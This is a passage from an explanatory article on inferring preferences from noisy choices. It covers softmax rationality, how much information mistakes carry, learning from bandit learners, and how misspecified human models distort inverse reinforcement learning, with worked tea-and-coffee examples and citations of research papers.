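In the top two rows, the twentieth demonstrator knew every portal and was therefore optimal. The bottom two rows are the waiters' problem on a larger scale. No demonstrator was better than the others, but together they knew every portal. The method based on limits combined what they knew, while the softmax fit hardly improved, because for any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past it.

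The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. After training, Kim and colleagues checked how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. A model that scored all answers equally would get 50 percent. The softmax method averaged 32 percent because it learned to favor what the demonstrators usually wrote. The method based on limits averaged 70 percent, with results rising from 64 percent with one demonstrator to 75 percent with all five.

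Neither test shows that limits are better than frequencies when people behave like softmax demonstrators, because the simulated demonstrators made mistakes out of ignorance instead. The baseline also helped the method based on limits. In the arithmetic test, the baseline was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. Comparing the demonstrators with it picks out exactly the calls they got right, which probably explains much of the improvement. Even with all five tools covered, the model preferred the wrong answer in about a quarter of the problems.

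Limits do have one advantage that doesn't depend on these setups. Kim and colleagues construct a case with one nearly perfect demonstrator and many bad ones. A softmax fit pools all the choices, so with enough bad demonstrators it will favor the wrong action, even if it uses a higher β for the good one. With limits, the bad demonstrators can't outweigh the good one, because the good one's tight limit excludes rewards that make the right action much worse than the wrong one, and the others' loose limits can't bring those rewards back.

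All of this depends on knowing the limits, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be possible in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too generous only leaves more rewards in the set. If the housemate who drinks coffee loses 2 a morning but the observer believes the loss is at most 1.5, the observer will rule out case B, the true case, and send the friend to the kiosk.

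## How many mistakes are needed?

With unlimited data, an observer can infer the value gap from a softmax demonstrator's choices for any β above zero. With limited data, some values of β are much more useful than others. If the person in the kitchen almost never picks coffee over tea, the observer has hardly any mistakes to count. If the person picks almost at random, mistakes are common, but their frequency barely depends on the gap.

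(Apart from results credited to a source, the numbers for softmax demonstrators below are direct calculations from the softmax formula, not published findings.)

### How much one choice reveals

Suppose the kitchen offers only tea and coffee, tea is better by Δ, and the observer knows β. The person picks tea with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number, here Δ. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each choice's probability and find how fast it changes as Δ increases:

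tea: β(1 − p)

coffee: −βp

A cup of tea therefore moves the observer's estimate of the gap up, and a cup of coffee moves it down. When β and Δ are both 1, p is 0.73, so the two slopes are 0.27 and −0.73. Coffee is the rarer choice, and each cup moves the estimate almost three times as far. The Fisher information is the average of the squared slopes:

p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

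Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the same formula for people who compare two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the choice is, and is largest when p is one half. The factor β² measures how strongly the choice depends on value. Both have to be reasonably large. At β = 0, for example, the choices split evenly whatever the gap in value. Xing warns that an even split can therefore mean either that the options are about equally good or that the person hardly responded to the difference between them.

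Information from separate choices adds up. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated gap (roughly, its typical error) is

1 / √(n × β²p(1 − p)),

so halving the error takes four times as many choices.

### The best amount of noise

An error of 0.1 is small if the gap is 5 and large if the gap is 0.2, so it helps to look at the error as a fraction of the gap. If x stands for βΔ, a standard error of 10 percent takes

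n = 100 / [x²p(1 − p)]

choices. Here are some examples:

| βΔ | Better action taken | Choices needed | Mistakes expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 | 640 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 140 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 1 |

The number of choices is smallest when x²p(1 − p) is largest. As x grows, x² rises at a proportional rate of 2/x, while p(1 − p) falls at a proportional rate of tanh(x/2), which is the same as 2p − 1. The two balance when

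x × tanh(x/2) = 2,

which gives x ≈ 2.4. For a given gap, the most informative demonstrator takes the better action about 92 percent of the time and makes a mistake about once in twelve choices. The exact figure isn't critical. A demonstrator who is right anywhere from 75 to 98 percent of the time needs at most twice as many choices.

This optimum is hard to use directly because the best β depends on the gap the observer is trying to measure. A person whose choices are ideal for measuring a gap of 2.4 is far too reliable for measuring a gap of 10. An observer also usually can't set a person's β.

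An observer can sometimes choose which options to offer. With β fixed, each choice gives more information when the options are close in value. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) describes this for players whose games follow the softmax rule. The information in a game shrinks exponentially as the difference in skill grows, so the best way to compare two players is to look at their results against a third player of similar strength.

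The same trick makes large gaps measurable. If β is 1 and perfect tea is better than plain water by 10, an observer who offers only those two needs about 22,000 choices to measure the gap with a 10 percent error. If the observer adds three weaker teas, spaced so that each of the five drinks is better than the next by 2.5, they can measure each of the four steps with about 57 choices and add the results. This gives the same accuracy for the whole gap with fewer than 230 choices. This total is slightly optimistic, since each step has about a 1 percent chance of producing no mistakes. The method also relies on the gaps adding up, as they do for a softmax demonstrator.

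*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information in a similar way to decide which pairs of answers people should compare to help train a language model. It favors a varied set of pairs in which neither answer is almost certain to win.

### Easier questions than the size of the gap

Earlier, the observer watched 1,000 mornings of tea, coffee and water with β = 1. With three options, the standard error of the log-odds between two of them is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts. In case A, the estimated gap between tea and coffee is 1.00 ± 0.07, based on 705 teas and 260 coffees. The gap between coffee and water is less certain, at 2.01 ± 0.18, because the rarer choice mostly determines the error and the person drank water only 35 times.

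Deciding between case A and case B takes far less data, because the observer already knows that one of them is true. Each morning shifts the odds toward the true case by an average of 8 percent if that is case A and 7 percent if it is case B. Starting from even odds, the observer will typically reach 99 to 1 after about 57 mornings in case A and 71 in case B.

Finding out which of two options is better can be easier still. Suppose the observer knows the size of the gap but not its direction. Xing proves that an observer who wants to be wrong at most a fraction α of the time needs at least

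2(1 − 2α)² / [x × tanh(x/2)]

choices. For α = 5 percent, this is 4 choices when x is 1 and 325 when x is 0.1. Measuring the gap to within 10 percent would take about 510 choices in the first case and 40,000 in the second. These bounds are minimums, so the true requirement may be higher, but they show how the two tasks differ. As a gap grows, it keeps getting easier to see which option is better. Once βΔ passes 2.4, it gets harder to see by how much.

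### When there are no mistakes to count

The bottom row of the table is misleading because the standard error formula is an approximation that needs a good number of both right and wrong choices. At βΔ = 10, a run of 22,000 choices contains one mistake on average, and 37 percent of such runs contain none. In those runs, the log-odds are the logarithm of 22,000 divided by zero, so the estimated gap is infinite. Even at βΔ = 5, with four mistakes expected in 600 choices, the 10 percent figure is only rough, and about one run in fifty has no mistakes. To see about 20 mistakes at βΔ = 10, an observer would have to watch 440,000 choices.

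A common fix is to add one half to each count before taking the ratio, as Xing does when estimating how often people prefer one chatbot to another. If someone picks tea 1,000 times and coffee never, this gives log(1,000.5/0.5) = 7.6. Adding a tenth instead would give 9.2, and the data give no reason to prefer either number.

What the data do provide is a lower bound. If the person picked coffee more than 0.3 percent of the time, a run of 1,000 teas would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. With 95 percent confidence, the mistake rate is therefore at most 0.3 percent, so

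βΔ ≥ log(0.997/0.003) ≈ 5.8.

The gap is at least 5.8/β, but it could be 10/β or 1,000/β. Observing more choices of tea raises this lower bound slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. After a million choices of tea and none of coffee, the bound would be 12.7/β.

If the person picks coffee exactly once in 1,000 mornings, a 95 percent confidence interval for βΔ runs from about 5.2 to 10.6. That interval is wide, but it has an upper end. If the person only ever picked tea, it would have none, no matter how many mornings were observed.

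### What the mistakes cost

So far, the only cost has been the number of choices the observer must watch. But mistakes also cost the demonstrator something. The reward they lose by not always taking the best action is their regret, and for two actions it averages (1 − p)Δ per choice. Dividing the Fisher information by the regret gives

β²p(1 − p) / [(1 − p)Δ] = β²p/Δ.

For a given gap, more reliable demonstrators, those with a higher β, always give more information for each unit of reward they lose. The last column of the table shows how large the difference is. If the gap is 1, each mistake loses one unit of reward, so measuring the gap to within 10 percent requires the demonstrator to lose about 640 units when β is 0.5, 19 when β is 2.4 and 4 when β is 5.

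Suppose two demonstrators each make 20 mistakes when the gap is 1. With β = 1, this takes about 74 choices, and the log-odds have a standard error of 0.26. With β = 5, it takes about 3,000 choices, and the standard error is 0.22. The observer divides the log-odds by β to get the gap, so the gap's standard error is 0.26 for the first demonstrator and 0.045 for the second, even though both lose the same total value through their mistakes.

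If observing choices is no burden, a higher β is always more efficient, so no value is best. If it is a burden, the best β is finite. When observing a choice is as burdensome as a mistake, the most efficient way to measure the gap is with βΔ at about 2.5. When observing is a hundredth as burdensome, the best βΔ is about 4.4, where the demonstrator is right about 99 percent of the time. Someone with years of easily collected records of a careful expert may therefore be better off than someone with a short record of a careless one, as long as the expert's records contain some mistakes.

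### Demonstrators who are still learning

A softmax demonstrator knows what each option is worth and sometimes picks a worse one anyway. People also pick worse options because they haven't yet found out which ones are worse. Someone who has just moved to a town with two lunch places has to try both, and since a good place can serve a bad meal, one visit to each isn't enough to tell which is better.

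Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with different unknown payouts. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies the reverse problem, in which an observer sees which option the learner picks each time, but not the outcome, and tries to work out how much worse the other options are than the best one. The paper assumes the learner faces the problem only once, so the observer has a single sequence of choices.

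They prove a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. Suppose each visit is either satisfying (1) or not (0), and the average for each place is between 1/4 and 3/4. Then for any such pair of averages, there is another pair with a slightly different average for the worse place, and in at least one of the two cases the observer's expected error about that place is at least

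1/16 × 1/√n,

where n is the expected number of visits to the worse place in the original case. (If n is below 1, the limit is simply 1/16.) The constant is small, so the bound itself is not very demanding. What matters is the square root: to halve the limit, the learner has to try the worse place four times as often.

The same limit applies to an observer who can taste every meal, so watching more cleverly can't avoid it. The learner's own experience doesn't contain the missing information. Raising β lets a softmax demonstrator reveal a gap precisely with a few rare mistakes because the demonstrator already knows the gap, whereas a learner who has been to a place five times doesn't.

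Trying the worse option often is necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Guo and colleagues give the example of a strategy called explore-then-commit. The learner picks options at random for a fixed period, then settles permanently on whichever has done best. For 1,000 lunches, the random period might last about 100. During that time the choices don't depend on the meals at all, much like those of the half-asleep person at the drinks machine. Afterward they reveal which place did better, but not by how much. The newcomer may have eaten at the worse place 50 times and know quite well how bad it is, but none of that shows in their choices. (An observer who could watch many newcomers with the same tastes would learn more, because a smaller gap would lead more of them to settle on the wrong place.)

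A learner at the other extreme returns to a place after a good meal and goes elsewhere after a bad one, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift. Every choice reveals how the previous meal turned out. If the person goes back after 80 percent of their visits to one place and 50 percent of their visits to the other, those percentages are how often each place serves a good meal. This is a bad way to choose lunch, since the person would always eat about 29 percent of their meals at the worse place, however long they had been learning.

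Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that a helper who sees only this person's requests, and can override them, could do as well as one who saw every reward. In their simulations, with four options and 50 rounds, such a team lost 3.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for the best learner acting alone. They also tested how much an observer could infer from five choices by a win-stay, lose-shift learner. An observer who knew the strategy gave the true rewards about 2.6 times the probability density they had before any choices were seen. An observer who assumed the learner already knew the rewards and made occasional random errors raised that density by only about 14 percent.

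### When the learner gives up on an option

Most good learning strategies fall between these extremes. They stop trying an option once it looks bad enough, and how long that takes depends on how bad the option is. Guo and colleagues show how to estimate the gap from this timing for two standard families of algorithms.

The first family, successive elimination, tries all the remaining options in turn and keeps an average for each. It also keeps a margin of error C, which shrinks as the number of tries grows. When an option's average falls more than 2C behind the leader's, the algorithm drops it for good. The observer can't see the averages but can see when the option disappears, and at that moment the gap between the averages must be close to 2C. The margin depends only on the number of tries, so an observer who knows the algorithm can calculate it. In one version,

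C = √(2 log T / t),

where T is the planned number of rounds and t is the number of times the algorithm has tried each remaining option. If T is 10,000 and an option disappears after 295 tries, C is 0.25 and the estimated gap is 0.5. If it lasts for 1,179 tries, the estimated gap is 0.25.

The second family, called upper confidence bound or UCB, never drops an option. It scores each option by its average so far plus a bonus for being relatively untested, and picks the option with the highest score. The bonus has the same formula as C, except that t is the number of tries of that option. When the algorithm switches from the worse option back to the better one, their scores must be nearly equal, so the difference between their averages is close to the difference between their bonuses. Suppose the last such switch comes after 60 tries of the worse option and 5,000 of the better one. The bonuses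 are 0.55 and 0.06, so the estimated gap is 0.49.

Guo and colleagues show that the observer can't accurately calculate the gap Δ just from how often the learner picked each option in total. In theory, a good learner tries a worse option about (log T)/Δ² times, multiplied by some constant, but that constant differs between options. If the observer's constant is wrong by a factor of four, the estimated gap is wrong by a factor of two, and a longer record doesn't correct it. The estimates based on switching do improve with more data. Their error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum if T is large enough.

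With two options, the learner's regret is the gap times the number of tries of the worse option. Substituting this into the lower bound gives an error of order

√(Δ / regret).

The formula for a softmax demonstrator is the same except for an extra factor of 1/(β√p), which a high β can make as small as we like. A learner's formula lacks this factor, so more accurate estimates always require more regret. Efficient learners are therefore hard to learn from, because the number of times they try a worse option grows only with the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million at most doubles that number, which would lower the minimum error by only 29 percent.

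Guo and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations. They varied a setting that controlled how much each algorithm explored, and ran it on two options with averages of 1 and 0.5. The runs with more exploration had more regret and led to better estimates. When they plotted the squared error against regret, the results for different settings fell on nearly the same line, with the squared error roughly halving each time regret doubled. With four options, the worst ones were the hardest to measure because the algorithm stopped choosing them soonest.

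They also tried a more practical use: working out the results of past experiments from the order in which someone ran them. The data covered fast-charging methods for batteries and came from real measurements and physical simulation. A UCB algorithm chose which of 20 methods to test next, and the observer estimated how long batteries would last under each one without seeing any results. The estimates improved as the sequence grew longer. One method's battery life was easier to estimate at low temperatures because the methods differed less, so the algorithm kept testing it for longer. Across all the methods, batteries lasted between 901 and 962 cycles at low temperatures and between 573 and 1,208 at high temperatures. A similar test used measurements of how thousands of fruit fly genes affect the influenza virus. The error for one gene stayed about the same whether the algorithm was choosing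 among 100, 200 or 400 genes.

All these demonstrators were algorithms that the observer knew in detail. If the observer knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in its margin of error, the method still gives the ratios between gaps, for example that one option is twice as far behind the best as another. A person looking for a lunch place doesn't follow a published formula, and people often choose at random. Guo and colleagues leave learners who choose at random to future work.

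### Recovering what the learner believes

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners who choose at random, and tries to recover the gap that the learner currently believes exists between two options, rather than the true gap. If the newcomer's first three meals at the better place happened to be bad, they will think it is the worse one, and their choices will reflect that belief.

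A well-known strategy of this kind is Thompson sampling. For each option, the learner draws a plausible value from their current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. An option that looks worse still has a chance, especially if the learner has rarely tried it. Petriconi and colleagues work with a close relative of this strategy whose probabilities have a simple formula:

q = v((μ − κ) / σ).

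Here q is the probability of picking an option, μ is the learner's estimate of its average reward, and σ is how uncertain that estimate is. The function v is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal curve. The number κ is the same for every option and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who knows q can run the formula backward. Applying the inverse of v gives a number z for each option, and then μ = zσ + κ. The observer doesn't know κ, but it cancels when we subtract one option's μ from another's, just as the sum S cancels in the softmax formula:

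believed gap = z₁σ₁ − z₂σ₂.

The observer still needs σ. If rewards are normally distributed with a known spread, and the observer knows how uncertain the learner was at the start, σ depends only on how often the learner has tried each option, so the observer can calculate it without seeing any rewards.

For example, suppose a newcomer's initial uncertainty and the variation between meals both have a standard deviation of 1. After 24 visits to one place and 8 to the other, the values of σ are 0.20 and 0.33. If the newcomer now picks the first place 80 percent of the time, and v is the cumulative normal curve, the values of z are 0.84 and −0.84. The believed gap is 0.84 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.33 = 0.45.

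### Why the inversion becomes unstable

In the example, a small error in the probabilities would barely change the estimate. If the observer thought the newcomer picked the second place 21 percent of the time instead of 20, the estimated gap would be 0.43 instead of 0.45. The same one-point error matters more when the newcomer has almost made up their mind. If they pick the second place only 0.1 percent of the time, the believed gap is 1.65, but an observer who put the figure at 1.1 percent would estimate 1.22. If the observer saw no visits to the second place and took its probability to be zero, the estimate would be infinite.

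This happens because v is nearly flat at both ends, so very different gaps lead to almost the same probability. The softmax curve has the same problem. A small error in p causes an error in the gap that is 1/[βp(1 − p)] times as large. With β = 1, the factor is about 6 when p is 0.8 and about 1,000 when p is 0.999.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner picks something other than its usual favorite, and in which both the pick and the favorite have a probability of at least γ. A higher γ makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. The usable rounds run out as the learner becomes convinced that one option is best, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from rounds when it was still undecided.

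The observer also has to estimate the choice probabilities. A single choice doesn't reveal a probability, and the learner's beliefs may change after every round. The simplest solution is a learner who updates only after a batch of choices, so the probabilities stay fixed within each batch and the observer can estimate them by counting. Larger batches give better estimates but slow the learner's improvement.

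In simulations with four options and 20,000 choices, Petriconi and colleagues used batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Their formula guarantees with 95 percent confidence that every probability estimated from a batch of 500 is within about 9 percentage points of the truth. For batches of 2,000, the margin is about 4 points. For learners who update after every choice, the researchers tried using frequencies from the previous 20 to 100 choices, but they have no guarantee for this method.

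When the observer knew the probabilities and the formula exactly, the method recovered the believed gaps exactly. Petriconi and colleagues also applied it to Thompson sampling and two other strategies that follow somewhat different formulas. The average error over all rounds fell as the learners settled down, mainly because skipped rounds counted as having no error. On the rounds the method used, the error leveled off above zero.

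## What goes wrong when the mistakes are misread?

An observer learns β times each value gap from a softmax demonstrator's choices. Up to now the observer has known β, but in practice they usually don't. In case A, where tea is worth 3, coffee 2 and water 0, the log-odds are 1 for tea over coffee and 2 for coffee over water. Those are the value gaps if β is 1, but if β is 0.5, the gaps are 2 and 4. Halving β and doubling every gap leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so the observer can't tell which is right by watching for more mornings.

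A wrong β doesn't change the ratios between one person's gaps. Whatever β is, coffee is two thirds of the way from water to tea, so the friend should go to the kiosk unless the café has tea on more than two thirds of days. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves more generally that, in tasks with many steps, an observer who assumes softmax with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where they watched the demonstrator. The softmax model has this guarantee for no other error about the demonstrator.

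Misreading the mistakes makes comparisons between people unreliable. Suppose Ana picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time and Ben picks it 95 percent of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 and 3. Ben may care three times as much as Ana, or he may care equally and choose three times as consistently. If only one tea bag is left, their choices don't show who would miss it more.

The same problem arises within one person if β changes. Someone who chooses breakfast in a hurry and lunch with time to think will seem to care more about lunch. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human judgments, therefore lets β depend on the answer a person is judging.

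### The wrong noise curve

Older studies also provide evidence that people make fewer mistakes when the gap between the options is larger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a 1937 study of favorite colors and Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 study of gambles. Mosteller and Nogee estimated what sums of money were worth to each person from gambles that the person accepted about half the time. In the remaining choices, people picked the better option more often as the estimated gap grew.

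This supports a rising curve, but not the softmax curve in particular. Suppose the kitchen offers two drinks at a time, and the person picks tea over coffee 90 percent of the time and tea over water 99.9 percent of the time. Softmax converts these percentages to gaps with a logistic curve, and Thurstone's method uses a normal one:

| | Tea over coffee (90%) | Tea over water (99.9%) | Ratio of gaps |
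|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2.20 | 6.91 | 3.1 |
| Normal curve | 1.28 | 3.09 | 2.4 |

The two curves use different units, but their ratios should still match, and they don't. Coffee is 68 percent of the way from water to tea under the logistic curve and 59 percent under the normal curve. If the café has tea on 63 percent of days, the friend should therefore go to the kiosk under the logistic curve and to the café under the normal curve. The curves differ mainly when mistakes are rare. For choice rates of 60 and 75 percent, where mistakes are common, both give a ratio of about 2.7.

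A third comparison, coffee against water, can help. If the gaps add up, the person should pick coffee 99.1 percent of the time under the logistic curve and 96.5 percent under the normal one. But this test only works if the noise is the same for every pair of drinks, and nobody can observe the noise directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example from economics in which the result depended on this assumption. In 2000, Buschena and Zilberman compared expected utility, the theory that people value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, with alternatives. Their data favored the alternatives if the noise was equally large in every choice, but none did better than expected utility when they let the noise vary.

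Assuming the wrong curve matters less if the observer only wants to know which option is best. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes softmax still identifies the best actions, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. An observer who assumes an optimal demonstrator has no such guarantee. After just one cup of coffee and one of water, this observer would have to conclude that all three drinks were equally good.

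Algorithms that learn from people's comparisons have the same weakness. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports that most of the methods it tested did significantly worse when they assumed a logistic curve but the true one was a straight line. Its own method held up because it uses only the direction of each estimated preference.

Another approach is to learn the curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the curve as completely unknown but assumes it is the same for every comparison. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) fits a blend of three normal curves alongside the preferences. This blend can approximate a logistic curve, but it gives very rare mistakes too low a probability.

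### Careless errors

Even a softmax demonstrator may have half-asleep mornings at the drinks machine. Suppose β is 1, but on 2 percent of mornings the person presses one of two buttons at random. Half of those presses are wrong, so the person makes careless errors 1 percent of the time. An observer who doesn't know about them would infer these gaps:

| True gap | Wrong choices | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
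| 1 | 27.4% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.6 |

The log-odds cannot exceed log(0.99/0.01), which is about 4.6. The observer estimates small gaps almost correctly but can't tell a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

This weakens the case for learning from careful experts. If an expert with β = 5 makes careless errors 1 percent of the time, true gaps of 1 and 2 are estimated as 0.82 and 0.92, because most of the expert's mistakes are careless.

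An observer can add careless errors to the model, but then needs to know how common they are. Suppose the true gap is 5, β is 1 and the true rate of careless errors is 1 percent. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.5 percent will infer a gap of 4.4, and one who assumes 1.5 percent will infer a gap of 6.4.

### One person or a crowd?

Suppose a canteen sells 700 soups and 300 salads to 1,000 customers. If one person had made all these choices by softmax with β = 1, the utility gap between soup and salad would be log(700/300), or about 0.85, a weak preference for soup. But the same counts could come from 700 people who always want soup and 300 who always want salad.

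An observer who believes the preference is weak would treat every salad order as a mistake that loses 0.85. Taking salad off the menu would then seem to make customers better off by 0.25 on average. But if each customer actually prefers their favorite by 10, removing salad would leave 300 people worse off by 10 each, an average loss of 3 per customer.

Tracking each customer's orders would quickly reveal the error. A wavering customer would choose the same dish on two consecutive visits 58 percent of the time, while customers with firm tastes would always repeat their choice.

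Even the inferred direction of the average preference can be wrong. If 700 people prefer soup by 1 point and 300 prefer salad by 10, the canteen sells 700 soups and 300 salads, although salad is better by 2.3 points on average.

### Overestimating the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a wrong β is harmless if the observer has unlimited data and can make up for the error by rescaling the reward. The observer in the kitchen can't rescale it, because they know that the values are exactly those of case A or case B.

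Suppose case B is true and β is 1, but the observer believes that β is 5. The person drinks coffee about one morning in nine. If β were 5, coffee would be very rare in both cases, but 147 times as likely in case A, where it is 1 worse than tea, as in case B, where it is 2 worse. The first cup of coffee therefore makes the observer 99 percent sure of case A, which is the wrong answer, and later cups make the observer even more certain of it.

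*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 possible rewards. The observer saw only five pieces of feedback at a time, and either assumed β = 1, knew the true β, or estimated it from practice tasks with known rewards. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 led to much worse results than estimating β. The assumption did little harm when they were more reliable than β = 1 implies.

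Under the softmax formula, a large mistake is almost impossible when β is high. Ghosal and colleagues prove that under the true reward, the probability of a mistake is at most exp(−β × gap), where the gap is how much less reward the mistake earns than the best choice. For a gap of 1, this limit is 37 percent if the observer assumes β = 1 and 0.005 percent if they assume β = 10. An observer who assumes β = 10 will therefore almost rule out the true reward after one such mistake.

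Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is uncertain. They also offer a proof that the true reward always fits an optimal demonstrator's choices best, whatever β the observer assumes, but the proof omits the sum in the softmax denominator, and the kitchen example contradicts its conclusion. Suppose case A is true and the person drinks tea every morning. An observer who assumes β = 1 expects tea on 71 percent of mornings in case A and 84 percent in case B, so after 26 mornings they are 99 percent sure of case B. They still know that tea is best, but their estimate of the gap comes entirely from the assumed β.

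Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people. They told each person to pursue five rewards, one at a time, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward. The demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery. When the researchers estimated β from four of the rewards, they could infer the fifth from demonstrations more accurately than when they assumed β = 1. For comparisons, where people were close to perfect, estimating β did not make the inference worse.

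The benefit was particularly large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β, so an observer with the wrong β may also request the less informative kind. The study supports estimating β, but it didn't separately test whether guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. It also relied on people pursuing a reward someone else had given them.

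### Treating a bias as noise

Using the wrong β does much less harm than using softmax for someone whose mistakes follow a different pattern. Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every demonstrator with their simulated biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, as softmax with β = 10. In the random tasks, this did far more damage than switching between any two biases had done when the observer knew the correct model. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. Ignoring them leaves the log loss at 4.16, but an observer who becomes convinced of a wrong reward may give the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a log loss of 6.9.

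On the slippery ice, for example, a demonstrator who looked at most four steps ahead went to the lower of two rewards because the upper one was too far away to notice. A softmax demonstrator would go there only if the lower reward was worth nearly as much as the upper one, so the observer concluded that it was.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength made much better inferences than one who assumed softmax. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and steeply discounting the future, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

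Some of the damage may have come from fixing β at 10, which makes unexplained choices count as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β could make up for three of the same biases. Estimating β helped with short-sightedness and with a focus on peak experiences, though an observer with the correct model often did much better. It didn't help with optimism. This was partly because the best-fitting β varied more across rewards, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over to the next.

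An observer can fit the behavior perfectly and still give bad advice, as the walk to the park shows. As before, an hour at home is worth 1, the walk to the park 0, an hour in the park 4 and the walk back 2. Suppose a friend with these tastes and β = 1 thinks only about the current hour. When at home, the friend stays there 73 percent of the time, and when in the park, 88 percent of the time. Now suppose the observer knows β and the value of both walks, but believes that the friend plans ahead with a discount rate of 0.5. The observer will conclude that an hour at home is worth 2 and an hour in the park 3. These values reproduce the friend's choices exactly, but they make staying home the best long-term plan, while under the true rewards it is better to walk to the park.

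Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the standard models is guaranteed to identify the best policy if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or the chances of each outcome. At the time, they expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results. Their later work found that even mild errors of this kind can lead to very large errors in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) contrasts this with β, which can be wrong by any amount without causing such errors. Like the theorem about changed environments, these results concern the worst case.

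### When small errors stay small

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behavior, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result suggesting that it is and another suggesting that it isn't.

When a task has a continuous range of actions, such as how many grams of sugar to put in tea, a small error in the observer's model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed choices, it is possible to construct a demonstrator whose probabilities are as close as we like to the observer's model, but whose reward is far from the one the observer infers. The construction changes the probabilities only at the exact amounts the observer saw. If the person once used 7.3128 grams, the demonstrator's probabilities have a sharp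 spike there. The spike is so narrow that it barely affects the overall probabilities, but it completely changes how well each reward fits the data. A real person's habits are unlikely to line up with the observer's sample in this way.

The good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this assumption,

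average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, and c measures how sharply the logarithm of each probability curves as the reward changes. If D shrinks, so does the limit on the error.

This limit is more useful when c is larger. For a softmax choice between two options, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), the same Fisher information that determines how many choices an observer needs. With β = 1 and gaps of up to 3, the multiplier 2/c is about 44. With gaps of up to 10, it is about 44,000, so the limit is of little use when mistakes are very rare. Careless errors can break the assumption, because the probability of a mistake levels off at 1 percent instead of continuing to fall.

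Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in small grid tasks and in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated demonstrators misjudged the controls, thought too little about the future or were still learning. In every case, smaller errors in the model of the demonstrator were associated with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash too early because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten. As they moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and the researchers treated ten people as a single demonstrator.

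Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, since two rewards can be numerically close and still lead to very different behavior. They also point out that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that it isn't clear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task where it fails.

### Values or flaws?

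All these observers start with some model of how the person makes mistakes. Learning this model from behavior too would be better, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from their flaws.

A person can be modeled as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. Someone who drinks tea every morning might love tea and choose well, hate tea and always choose the worst option, or care about nothing and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior, and the second still does in every new situation if the person reliably picks what they like least.

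Softmax frequencies show the relative sizes of the gaps between a demonstrator's values, but the observer has to assume that β is positive to know which option in each pair the demonstrator values more. A demonstrator with β = −1 and values of −3, −2 and 0 for tea, coffee and water chooses each drink as often as one with β = 1 and values of 3, 2 and 0.

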